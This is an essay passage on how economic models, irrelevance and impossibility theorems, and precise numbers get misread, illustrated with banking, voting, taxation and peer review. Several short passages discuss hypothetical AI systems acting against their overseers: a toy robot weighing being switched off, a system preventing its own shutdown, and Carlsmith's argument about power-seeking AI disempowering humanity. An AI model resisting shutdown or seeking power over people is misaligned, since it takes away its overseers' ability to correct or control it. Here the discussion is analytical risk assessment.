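Theorists have other defences. They often say that an assumption keeps a model *tractable*, meaning simple enough to solve. Pfleiderer compares this to looking for lost keys under a street lamp when you know you dropped them in the dark. The assumption may be a good one for a bookshelf model, but being convenient does not make it true. Complexity is no better, because a doubtful assumption that would be obvious in a simple model is easy to miss among twenty others. He also thinks theorists win more prestige for subtle and elegant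 models than for obvious ones. (The economic theorist Ran Spiegler devoted a 2024 book, *The Curious Culture of Economic Theory*, to his profession's customs.)

Another common defence is that an assumption is "standard in the literature". Using standard assumptions makes bookshelf models easier to compare, but the defence shows only that other people have assumed the same thing. Pfleiderer once heard a conference discussant tell an author who had defended an assumption badly that he should just make the assumption and move on.

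Physicists accept quantum mechanics even though its assumptions defy common sense, but this is weak support for Friedman. The theory's predictions match experiments to many decimal places, and physicists have no separate knowledge of what electrons are like that the assumptions could contradict. Economists have noisier data, and they know a great deal about people that a model's assumptions can contradict.

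### What an unrealistic model can teach

A model can still guide a decision without closely resembling the world. The blogger himaginary (2014), in *カメレオン* (Japanese for "chameleon"), quotes the question Paul Krugman asked about an assumption in response to Pfleiderer: "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?" An underground railway map, for example, shows distances inaccurately but is still the right map for changing trains.

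Pfleiderer borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian. Some models are *approximations*, which leave out small things, such as the cost of making a trade. Others are *caricatures*, which distort the world to bring out one feature. An approximation can supply a number, with some error, while a caricature may help people notice something but gives them no reason to trust its numbers.

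The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler defend many abstract models as sources of analogies. As Pfleiderer reports their view, a theorist creates an imaginary case, and other people reason from it to real problems, much as they would from a historical case. Akerlof's model of the used-car market is a good example. Romer applies it to academic papers, which shows that its value does not depend on how accurately it describes car dealers. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) list prediction by analogy, as opposed to prediction from general rules, among the ways economics might be a predictive science. Pfleiderer agrees with much of this, but he adds that an analogy is only as strong as the similarity between the two cases, and that people need the filter to judge that similarity.

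Robert Sugden, another economist, described models as "credible worlds" in an essay published in 2000. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups of people live on a chequerboard and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even when everyone is content to be in a local minority, the groups usually separate into blocks. No real city is a chequerboard, but Sugden thinks we may infer that something similar could be happening in real cities because the imaginary ones are coherent and seem like places that could exist. This inference gives a possible cause of segregation, but we would need evidence about a particular city, such as Chicago, to find out whether it is the main cause there.

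In *Economics Rules*, Dani Rodrik defends economists' models as a collection, and thinks the skill lies in choosing the right one for the circumstances. For example, a minimum wage reduces employment in a model with many competing employers but can increase it in a model with one dominant employer, so the choice between them depends on the local labour market. *Why the Problem Is Economics, Not Economists* (Moran, 2018) reports that Rodrik blames "economists, not economics" for the discipline's failures, because some economists mistake their models for the real world, though its title takes the opposite view. Whichever is to blame, a large collection of models makes the filter more necessary, because someone who may choose freely among them can find one to support any policy.

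### When nobody can test the prediction yet

Many arguments about advanced AI concern systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can check the arguments' main predictions against the outcome. Friedman thought that when no satisfactory test is possible in the near future, people have to rely on indirect evidence, and he allowed assumptions to play a part in it. An assumption is often itself a prediction about something else that people can observe. How much that observation counts as evidence depends on how closely what they observe is related to what the argument predicts. An experiment on today's AI systems can therefore support an argument about later systems, but only to the extent that the systems are alike in the relevant way.

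Pfleiderer's two conditions help show when an "as if" argument about AI is well supported. A chess program that has played millions of games has had constant feedback, and everybody knows the rules and what counts as winning, so it is reasonable to predict its moves as if it were calculating how to win. A general-purpose system that gets a chance to prevent its own shutdown may have had no practice at anything similar, and its developers may not know which goal, if any, its training produced. An "as if" claim about what it will do could still be true, but the analogy with the billiard player no longer supports it.

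People can also find out which assumptions matter by changing them inside the model. The robot in the corridor earned 1 at every step in the workshop and nothing while it was off. Now let it also collect a reward of *r* at every step while it is off. With a discount factor of γ, the two options are worth:

workshop: γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

off: *r*γ + *r*γ² + *r*γ³ + … = *r*γ/(1 − γ)

The workshop is better whenever *r* is less than 1, whatever the value of γ between 0 and 1. The conclusion therefore holds even if the earlier discount factor of 0.9 is unrealistic, but it depends on *r* being below 1. It is harder to tell whether an unrealistic assumption of optimality is also harmless, and Alex Turner and Richard Ngo have argued over this in connection with the power-seeking theorems.

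The blogger mathbabe (2014), in *Chameleon models*, thinks assumptions matter more as the stakes rise. This is right, but a doubtful model of a disaster may still deserve attention. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a disaster that costs 1,000. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%, so even a small chance that the model is right could justify it. However, a credible world shows only that the disaster could happen, which is true whether the chance is 10% or one in a billion, so the probability has to come from another source.

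Until evidence supports a model with unrealistic assumptions, the model is a good reason to look for evidence, and perhaps to take steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, but a poor reason to adopt an expensive policy or to drop a safeguard because the model predicts safety. Saying that the question is still open doesn't support either conclusion.

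## How have irrelevance and impossibility theorems been misread in economics?

An irrelevance theorem is a proof that, under stated conditions, some choice does not affect an outcome. The conclusions of irrelevance and impossibility theorems are short, and people often remember them without the conditions. The best-known irrelevance theorem in economics is about how companies raise money, and the best-known impossibility theorem is about voting. Economists also cited a theorem on capital taxation for about three decades before two of them showed that its usual conclusion does not follow from the models used to derive it.

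### The firm that borrows to buy back its shares

A company can raise money by borrowing or by selling shares, which entitle their owners to whatever profit remains after the company has paid everyone else. Money from shareholders is called *equity*. In *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, Modigliani and Miller (1958) showed that the mix of debt and equity has no effect on what a firm is worth in their basic model.

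Suppose a firm worth 1,000 earns 100 a year on average, all of which goes to its shareholders. Their return is 10%. The firm then borrows 500 at 5% and uses the money to buy back half its shares. It now pays 25 a year in interest, which leaves 75 for the remaining shareholders, whose shares are worth 500. Their return has risen to 15%.

Debt at 5% looks like a bargain next to equity at 10%, and somebody might expect a half-and-half mix to cost 7.5%. But the remaining equity now costs 15%, so the average is ½ × 5% + ½ × 15% = 10%, exactly as before. Shareholders want the extra return because their shares have become riskier:

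| The firm's earnings that year | Return on equity with no debt | Return on equity with debt of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | −1% |
| 100 | 10% | 15% |
| 180 | 18% | 31% |

The firm's business is as risky as before. Half as much equity now absorbs the same ups and downs, so each share's return varies twice as much. In general, if the whole firm returns ρ and lenders receive *r*, the return on equity is ρ + (ρ − *r*)*D*/*S*, where *D* is the firm's debt and *S* is its equity. Here that is 10% + 5% × 1 = 15%.

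We still need to show that the shares will be worth 500. Suppose investors liked the 15% so much that they paid 600 for them. An investor who owns 1% of the shares could sell them for 6, borrow 5 at 5%, and spend 10 on 1% of an identical firm that has no debt. After paying 0.25 in interest, she would have the same income as before, in good years and bad, and 1 left over. Investors would keep doing this until the price fell to 500. As the economist Morten Balling explains, nobody has a reason to pay a firm for a mix of debt and equity that they can arrange themselves at no cost.

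This argument assumes that investors can borrow as cheaply as firms and trade without fees, and that lenders are certain to be repaid. It also assumes that there are no taxes and that the firm's earnings don't depend on how it raises money. Modigliani and Miller acknowledged that these were drastic simplifications.

One misreading of the theorem is that financing never matters. It does matter if, for example, the government taxes profit at 20% but lets firms deduct the interest they pay. A firm that earns 100 a year and has no debt pays 20 in tax, leaving 80 for its investors. If the same firm pays 25 a year in interest, its taxable profit is 75 and its tax is 15, so its shareholders and lenders together receive 85.

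The opposite misreading is that the theorem is useless because its conditions are false. Someone who rejects it for that reason will probably go back to thinking that debt saves money because 5% is less than 10%. The theorem shows that the whole gain of 5 comes from lower taxes, and that it would disappear if the government taxed interest and profit the same way.

Miller himself used the theorem this way. In *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* (Chicago Booth Review, 2015), the economist Douglas Diamond sums up the point of the work as "Here's where it doesn't matter, so you can look for where it does." Miller spent part of his later career looking for where it does. He examined how investors could get around a heavier tax on dividends than on other investment income (with Myron Scholes, 1978) and how a dividend can reveal what managers know about the firm's prospects (with Kevin Rock,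 1985).

Miller and Modigliani published a second irrelevance theorem in 1961. Once a firm has chosen its investments, they argued, it has to sell new shares to pay a bigger dividend, so the size of the dividend does not affect the firm's value. Harry DeAngelo and Linda DeAngelo objected in 2006 that a firm can change its value by keeping cash it could have paid out. Diamond replies that keeping the cash is itself an investment decision, and the theorem holds those fixed. He is right, but that means the theorem covers less than the slogan "dividends don't matter" suggests. When activists press Apple to return its cash to shareholders, they are arguing about an investment decision, and the theorem can't settle whether keeping the cash is wise.

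### How much should banks borrow?

Banks' equity is called "capital", and regulators set a minimum for it. Admati and Hellwig (2019) argue in *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues* that this minimum is far too low. Banks typically fund less than 10% of their investments with equity, while healthy companies in other industries rarely fund less than 25% that way. A bank with $97 billion of deposits and $3 billion of equity becomes insolvent if it loses $4 billion on its loans, but it would survive the same loss if it had $85 billion of deposits and $15 billion of equity. In a 2013 book, Admati and Hellwig concluded that raising the requirement from 3% to 25% of a bank's assets would cost society nothing.

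Critics in the banking industry replied that this argument rests on the Modigliani-Miller theorem, whose assumptions are unrealistic. Admati and Hellwig answered that these critics confused the irrelevance result, which does not hold for real banks, with the reasoning behind it. Dividing a bank's risk differently among its investors does not by itself change the cost of its funding. A claim that equity is expensive must rest on something else, such as the tax deduction for interest or the expectation that the government will rescue the bank's lenders. Many of these factors make equity costly to the bank but not to society. In the earlier example, a firm that gives up its debt loses 5 a year, and taxpayers gain that 5.

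Even regulators have calculated as though the theorem had no bearing on banks. Balling describes a 2010 report for the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation. The report acknowledged good reasons to expect funding to become cheaper as banks became safer, but left this effect out of its estimates.

A more serious objection came from DeAngelo and Stulz (2013), in *Liquid-claim production, risk management, and bank capital structure*. They point out that nobody needs a bank in Modigliani and Miller's world, because everyone can already borrow, lend and trade freely. Real people need banks partly because they want a safe place to keep money that they can withdraw at any time. In DeAngelo and Stulz's model, some households and firms have no access to a perfect financial market and will accept a lower interest rate in return for this safety. Banks do have access,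 which they use to hedge away the risk in their assets, and they fund those assets largely with deposits that pay the lower rate. Equity takes the place of these deposits and loses the bank the saving on interest, so a bank with a lot of equity cannot compete. Borrowing heavily is therefore the best policy, even though the model contains no taxes, deposit insurance or bailouts.

DeAngelo and Stulz use an irrelevance theorem well. They name the condition that fails, work out what follows, and say when their own conclusion fails. If banks earn enough on their loans to cover their costs, and people want few safe deposits relative to the size of the banking system, safety carries no premium and any single bank's leverage is irrelevant again.

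The problem is in applying DeAngelo and Stulz's result to real banks. Admati and Hellwig complain that the model assumes away uncertainty, which is not quite accurate. The model includes risky securities, but in the basic version a bank can hedge the risk so completely that its depositors never lose money. Real deposits stay safe and available only while the bank is solvent, and equity helps keep it solvent. Because banks in the model cannot fail, it includes the deposits a bank gives up by using more equity but omits the protection equity gives to the remaining deposits. Admati and Hellwig add that a bank will tend to take on too much debt, even if deposits are as useful as DeAngelo and Stulz suppose, because its many lenders cannot easily act together to limit its borrowing.

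The paper's abstract says that high leverage is optimal "in a model", but its original title, "Why high leverage is optimal for banks", omitted that qualification. Pfleiderer, who has written about bank capital with Admati and Hellwig, invented Bacardi and Mondavi to parody the paper.

Cline (2015), in *Testing the Modigliani-Miller Theorem of Capital Structure Irrelevance for Banks*, used data on large American banks from the years around the financial crisis to estimate how far real banks depart from the theorem. If the theorem held exactly, raising equity from 10% to 25% of assets would leave a bank's average cost of capital unchanged. If shareholders demanded the same return however safe the bank became, that cost would rise by 1.125 percentage points. Cline's estimate, as reported by Balling, was a rise of 0.62 percentage points. Shareholders of safer banks did accept lower returns,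 but this offset only about 45% of the extra cost. If banks passed all of the remaining cost on to borrowers, a $100,000 loan would cost $620 more a year.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Cline's slides from the following year, *Estimating Optimal Capital Requirements for Banks* (2016), give separate results for two measures of the cost of equity. When he compares earnings with share prices, the effect of leverage is too small to distinguish clearly from zero. When he compares profits with the book value of equity, the effect is more than ten times as large. But debt raises the second measure by simple arithmetic, as it raised the return from 10% to 15% in the example, whether or not shareholders demand a higher return.

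Other researchers have found different offsets. David Miles, Jing Yang and Gilberto Marcheggiano estimated between 45% and 90% for British banks, depending on the method. Schmidt (2018), in *Bank Leverage, Capital Requirements and the Implied Cost of (Equity) Capital*, found only a weak adjustment in an international sample, and no statistically significant adjustment when banks cut deposits rather than other debt. That fits DeAngelo and Stulz's view that deposits are special, though government insurance could also make them special.

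The theorem is partly true for banks, but nobody knows precisely how much. Cline concludes that regulators should not treat higher requirements as free, though he accepts that the right level could be well above past ones once the damage from banking crises is counted. His estimates measure the increase in banks' costs, but not how much of that increase is merely a subsidy that taxpayers would stop paying. Admati and Hellwig's claim that society would bear no cost depends on that share, and on how much people would lose by having fewer deposits.

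### Does Arrow's theorem show that there is no popular will?

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which he set out in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), is about methods for combining the rankings of two or more voters into a single group ranking of three or more options. The group ranking must not go round in a circle. Arrow considered these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
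- *Unanimity*: if every voter prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two, and not on where anyone puts C.
- *No dictator*: there is no single voter whose preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

He proved that no method meets them all.

Majority voting fails to produce a consistent ranking for some combinations of voters' rankings. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

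Another method is to give each option points for its place in every ranking, say two for first and one for second. This always produces a result, but it violates independence. If three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two voters then move A below C, B wins by 7 points to 6, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

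In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used Arrow's theorem to argue against the idea that elections reveal what the people want and that governments therefore have a duty to carry it out. Different reasonable methods can pick different winners from the same votes, he wrote, and Arrow had shown that no method is free of serious faults. Politicians can exploit these faults by voting insincerely, controlling the order of votes, or raising a new issue to split a majority, so nobody looking at a result can tell whether it reflects people's preferences or manipulation. Riker concluded that the popular will is not a meaningful guide to policy, and that elections are valuable because they let voters remove officials from time to time.

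Gerry Mackie, another political scientist, replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He re-examined the historical cases that Riker and his followers had offered as examples of circular majorities, including Riker's account of how politicians used slavery to break up a ruling coalition before the American Civil War. He found almost all of the claims mistaken. He argued that circular majorities are rare in practice, and that reasonable voting methods usually agree when applied to the preferences people actually have. He also rejected independence as a requirement of fairness. Voters who put A below C give some evidence of how much they dislike A, and he saw no reason to require a voting method to ignore it.

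Mackie is right that Riker concluded more than Arrow's theorem supports. Arrow proved that every method fails for at least one combination of rankings, but not how often it fails. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of these (less than 6%) produce a circle under majority rule. Even that figure assumes that every combination is equally likely, which is not true of real electorates. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority rule produces no circles if the number of voters is odd, they all see the options as running from left to right, and each prefers options nearer to their own favourite.

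Riker's worry about manipulation is better founded. The two voters who moved A below C might really have disliked A that much, or they might have been pretending, to help B win. Their ballots would be the same either way. This is a reason to study how often people manipulate elections, but it doesn't show that the idea of a popular will is meaningless. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn pointed out in 1986 that Riker's own position is also at risk. He was content for voters to remove officials sometimes, even if they removed some of the wrong ones, but if election results are arbitrary, so are those removals.

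How much Arrow's theorem matters depends on what people want from a vote. It rules out a voting method that handles every possible disagreement and meets all his conditions, and it would equally rule out such a method for training AI on many people's rankings. It does little to undermine the more modest belief that when most voters prefer one candidate to each of the others, an election can find that candidate.

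### Should capital go untaxed in the long run?

In the mid-1980s, Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately derived a surprising result about taxes on income from capital, such as interest and profits. A government that chooses its taxes as well as possible may tax this income for a while, but should stop in the long run. The result became a standard reference point in the theory of taxation, and economists drew policy lessons from it. A well-known 1999 article was titled "Taxing Capital Income: A Bad Idea".

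Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, reexamined the original models and found that the conclusion does not follow from them. Unlike earlier critics, they did not object to the models' assumptions, and they took no position on whether the models are realistic.

Judd's main model has workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, who own all the capital and live off it. The government taxes capital and gives the money to the workers. Judd concluded that the best long-run tax was zero even if the government cared only about the workers. This was striking because one might expect such a government to tax capitalists heavily for ever.

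The proof looks at an economy that has settled down, so that nothing changes from year to year. Write β for the discount factor, *R** for the return on capital before tax, and *R* for the return after tax, with each return including the original sum (a return of 5% is 1.05). Capitalists keep their consumption steady only if *R* = 1/β. With a higher return they would save more, and with a lower one they would run down their wealth. The government's best policy satisfies another equation:

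[*u*′(*c*ₜ₊₁)/*u*′(*c*ₜ)] × *R** = 1/β + υₜ(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)

Here *u*′(*c*ₜ) is the value of a little more consumption to workers in year *t*, and υₜ is a ratio that compares its value to capitalists with its value to workers. The *multiplier* μₜ measures how much the government would gain from slightly relaxing a constraint, in this case that capitalists decide for themselves how much to save. If workers' consumption settles at a positive level, the fraction on the left is 1. If μ settles too, the last term is zero. That leaves *R** = 1/β, which equals the return after tax, so there is no tax.

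The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the economy and the multiplier settle down. Assumptions like this can produce badly wrong results. For example, if the endless sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … had a finite value *S*, everything after the first term would be twice the whole sum, so *S* = 1 + 2*S*, and therefore *S* = −1. The only error is the assumption that *S* is finite, since the sum grows without limit.

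Whether the multiplier μ settles depends on capitalists' *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, which measures how willing they are to shift consumption from one date to another when returns change. Most evidence puts this elasticity below 1. Straub and Werning show that μ could then settle only at a negative number, but μ starts at zero and under the equations it can never fall below zero. So the economy cannot settle down in the way the proof requires.

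Instead, the best tax on capital rises over time. When capitalists learn that taxes will be higher in the distant future, they have less reason to save, but they also expect to be poorer and so cut their spending now. The second effect is stronger if the elasticity is below 1, so they save more. More capital means higher wages and more to tax in the meantime, so the government does best by promising taxes that keep rising. In one of Straub and Werning's examples, with an elasticity of 0.8, the annual tax eventually approaches 85% of capitalists' wealth, including that year's return.

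If the elasticity is above 1, the tax does fall to zero, but it may take centuries, and the time needed grows without limit as the elasticity approaches 1. At exactly 1, the tax settles at 1 − β, which is 5% of wealth a year when β is 0.95, or about half of the income from capital. As in Lucas and Moll's paper on growth, the result depends on which limit is taken first. The tax goes to zero in the infinitely distant future for any elasticity above 1, but at any fixed date it is nearly 5% if the elasticity is close enough to 1. A policy described as "zero in the long run" could therefore mean heavy taxes for centuries.

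Chamley's model has a single type of household and a cap on the tax rate. He claimed that the tax would stay at the cap for some time and then drop to zero, because a tax that stayed there for ever would have consequences he called "absurd". Straub and Werning prove that it can be the best policy. With an elasticity below 1 and a large enough public debt, the government should take all the income from capital for ever, even when it could pay its bills without doing so. (Chamley did warn that the period of high taxes might be long.)

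In 1999, Kevin Lansing had already found a case of Judd's model, with an elasticity of exactly 1, in which the long-run tax was not zero. He thought it was an isolated exception. Reinhorn (2018), in *On optimal redistributive capital taxation*, showed that Judd and Lansing had both reasoned correctly from different assumptions. In Lansing's case, the multipliers in Judd's version of the problem grow without limit, so Judd's theorem does not apply.

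Reinhorn accepts Straub and Werning's mathematics but would set aside the cases in which the elasticity is below 1. In the version where the government cares only about workers, the best policy eventually drives workers' consumption towards zero, and Reinhorn thinks a model should match the stability of real developed economies. The reaction is understandable given such a strange result, but the argument is weak. Real economies are stable under the taxes governments choose, which is no evidence about what would happen under the best possible taxes, since no government has tried them.

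V. V. Chari, Juan Pablo Nicolini and Pedro Teles replied differently in *Optimal Capital Taxation Revisited* (2020). They gave the government more of the taxes that real governments use, including taxes on consumption and dividends, and limited how far it could reduce what households' initial wealth is worth to them. With the preferences that macroeconomists usually assume, the best policy is then never to discourage saving, even at the beginning. In their view, Straub and Werning's high taxes arise because the government wants to seize existing wealth and lacks a direct way to do it.

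Straub and Werning describe the mechanism in much the same way. In their version of Chamley's model, the government can't tax capital above a capped rate, so it can take more only by taxing for longer. The two sides therefore have little to disagree about in the mathematics. Chari, Nicolini and Teles proved a new theorem with a similar conclusion rather than repairing the original proofs. Whether it applies to a particular country depends on what taxes the country can collect and whether its government can be trusted not to seize wealth by other means.

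### Rules for reading such theorems

Readers of an irrelevance theorem should first list what it holds fixed and what it assumes, because each item is a place where the supposedly irrelevant choice might start to matter. If an assumption is false, researchers should measure how large the effect is and ask who pays for it, since a false assumption does not by itself prove the opposite of the conclusion. People who say that the choice does matter should be able to name the assumption that fails, as DeAngelo and Stulz did, and then show that their own model has not left out something just as important.

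How much an impossibility theorem matters depends on what would be lost by dropping or weakening each of its conditions, and on whether the failure occurs in every case, many cases, or a few unusual ones. A rare failure may be harmless unless someone can cause it on purpose. For example, a combination lock that opens to one wrong number in a million is good enough for a bicycle, but not for a vault if thieves can try a million numbers overnight.

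A theorem about the long run may assume something about how things turn out, such as that the economy settles down. Unlike assumptions a modeller is free to choose, such as how patient people are, these claims need their own proof, because they can contain most of the conclusion. Readers also need to know how long the long run is, and whether a slight change to a number in the model changes the answer. If the theorem is about the best policy, they also need to know which options the decision-maker had, since adding a tax or removing a cap can reverse the advice.

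## Do equations and numbers make a claim seem better supported than it is?

Few readers list a theorem's assumptions and ask what happens when each one fails. Readers often judge an argument outside their field partly by how it looks, and an equation may impress them even if it adds nothing to the argument. A figure such as "5.1%" can mislead even people who are not impressed by mathematics, because it suggests that somebody knew enough to rule out 2% and 12%.

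### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and suspected that his new colleagues sometimes added mathematics to make a paper look better. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research papers. He paid them 50 cents each to rate the abstracts of two real papers, one about food sharing in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. For each participant, he added the same sentence to the end of one randomly chosen abstract. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation full of unexplained symbols. Eriksson had adapted it from a paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

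On a scale from 0 to 100, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. Individual differences had a standard deviation of 21 points, so the effect was a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. It also varied by field. The last column shows the range of true averages that fits each result reasonably well (a 95% confidence interval, calculated here from Eriksson's figures):

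| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 2 to 8 |

Eriksson reports no effect among participants with medical degrees, but there were only sixteen of them, too few to rule one out. Only 12% of all participants had a doctorate, and nobody was reviewing work in their own speciality for a journal. The experiment is decent evidence that an equation can impress educated outsiders, but it provides very little evidence about how experts respond.

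Tests of a related effect have given mixed results. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and her colleagues found that non-experts were more satisfied with explanations of psychological findings when these included irrelevant brain science. But when Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested this in a classroom, in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*, the students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the brain science.

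Equations can also put readers off. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and how often other scientists had cited each paper by 2011. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from non-theoretical papers. Theoretical papers cited equation-heavy work about as often as other work.

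They found no such drop for equations in an appendix, and suggest moving some of the mathematics there. That advice goes further than their data, because the 95% interval for appendix equations runs from 35% fewer citations to 52% more, so they could have missed a sizeable drop. The study is also observational, and papers with many equations may be cited less because fewer biologists work on their topics.

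The two results are compatible because Eriksson asked people how good a piece of research seemed, while Fawcett and Higginson measured whether scientists cited papers. Somebody can be impressed by a paper, stop reading at the equations and never cite it. This would be bad for an argument about AI risk, which could gain a reputation among people who never examine it.

### Do AI reviewers trust equations?

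Researchers increasingly ask AI systems to assess papers and proofs, so a bias towards notation in those systems could spread widely. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had four AI models rate 7,083 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and compared their ratings with those of the human reviewers. Relative to the human ratings, and after adjusting for other differences between the papers, the AI ratings were 0.10 to 0.29 points lower on a ten-point scale, depending on the model, for the third of papers with the most formulas for their length than for the third with the fewest.

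Eriksson's result might lead people to expect the opposite. But the difference does not show that the models undervalue mathematics, because the human reviewers may have overvalued it. It is also small compared with the difference associated with long titles, for which AI ratings were 0.74 to 0.91 points higher relative to human ratings.

Proofs give a clearer test because an expert can say whether a proof is right. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI models to grade more than 1,300 university-level proofs that mathematicians had already marked. Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended to favour proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlations were 0.169 and 0.157, so typesetting accounted for less than 3% of the variation. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency but still passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had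 failed, compared with 75% for Llama.

A reviewer can also discuss an equation at length without noticing that it is wrong. In *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written reviews, 76% of GPT-5's reviews discussed a paper's equations or formal results in some depth, compared with 43% of human reviews and 29% of DeepSeek's. Those figures measure how often reviewers discuss the mathematics, not whether they catch errors in it. These models are older than the best ones now available, which may do better.

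### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career studying numbers that hide uncertainty. In a 2011 article, he used the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions of a policy's effects that depend on assumptions few people have reason to believe. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate that a health-care law would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The headline estimate came without a range, even though the law would change how millions of people and firms behaved.

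Manski's alternative is to start with what the data show without added assumptions. Suppose a government trains 1,000 unemployed people, traces 600 of them a year later, and finds that 360 have jobs. An analyst who assumes that the missing 400 have jobs at the same rate will report that 60% of the trainees are employed. Without any assumption about the missing people, the data show only that the figure is between 36%, if none of them have jobs, and 76%, if all of them do. Stronger assumptions narrow this range, but fewer people have reason to believe the result. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

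Officials often prefer a single figure to a range. Manski retells a story in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range, and Johnson replies that ranges are for cattle.

In 2013 Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, called the models that put a price on climate change "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". These models estimate the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide by linking emissions to warming, and warming to lost output. Pindyck argued that some inputs with large effects on the estimate, such as the rate at which the model discounts future harm, are largely a matter of choice. A loss of $1 million a century from now counts as $370,000 today at a discount rate of 1%, but only $52,000 at 3%.

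He objected even more to the *damage function*, the formula for how much output is lost at each level of warming. In the 2016 version of William Nordhaus's well-known DICE model, the loss is 0.236% of output multiplied by the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. In 2012, Martin Weitzman had proposed a formula with an extra term that stays tiny until warming becomes severe:

| Warming | Loss in DICE (2016) | Loss in Weitzman's formula |
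|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6 °C | 8.5% | 50% |

No modern economy has experienced six degrees of global warming, so we cannot know from experience which formula is right at that level. The formulas almost agree at two degrees, where there is more evidence. A reader who sees only the final price per tonne cannot tell that it depends on the choice of formula.

The best reply to Pindyck is that people can criticise a number once its author has shown where it came from. Pindyck could attack the damage function because Nordhaus had published it, and Weitzman could replace one part of it and see what changed. Refusing to name a figure can also amount to choosing zero. A US appeals court made this point in 2007, when it rejected fuel-economy rules for which regulators had put no value on lower carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied widely, but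 said the value was certainly not zero.

Pindyck does not object to numbers themselves. He later asked several hundred experts how likely they thought various economic losses were, and used their answers to calculate a price of his own. This was still guesswork, but anyone could see that. The reply therefore only partly answers his criticism of the models, because publishing a formula helps only those readers who look at it, and a complicated model gives most people a reason not to look.

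### Multiplying six guesses

The best-known attempt to put a number on the danger from power-seeking AI contains almost no mathematics. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoids relying on models of agents that maximise utility, and argues in prose for six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six gives the chance that all of them are:

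0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

That is about 5%. The table also shows what happens if somebody is ten percentage points less worried, or more worried, about every premise:

| Premise | Ten points lower | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems, at a feasible cost | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
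| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage of perhaps over $1 trillion | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 85% | 95% | 100% |
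| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Hardly anyone could defend 40% against 30% or 50% on questions like these, yet if all the premises in Carlsmith's argument move up or down together by ten points, the highest answer is about eight times the lowest. (The last premise can rise by only five points.) In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising each premise by about eight points would have been enough to produce that change.

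Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable" and asks readers to hold the numbers very lightly. He gives them because a phrase such as "significant risk" can mean 1% to one reader and 50% to another, and the two may never discover that they disagree. He also has two doubts that no single premise captures. The first is that the argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong. The second is that most of the people he discusses it with already worry about AI risk.

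This isn't mathiness by Romer's standard, because the words match the arithmetic and the author states the weaknesses. The 5% becomes misleading when somebody repeats it without mentioning those weaknesses, much as "Q shows that X" becomes misleading when people drop the assumptions and treat X as a fact about the economy.

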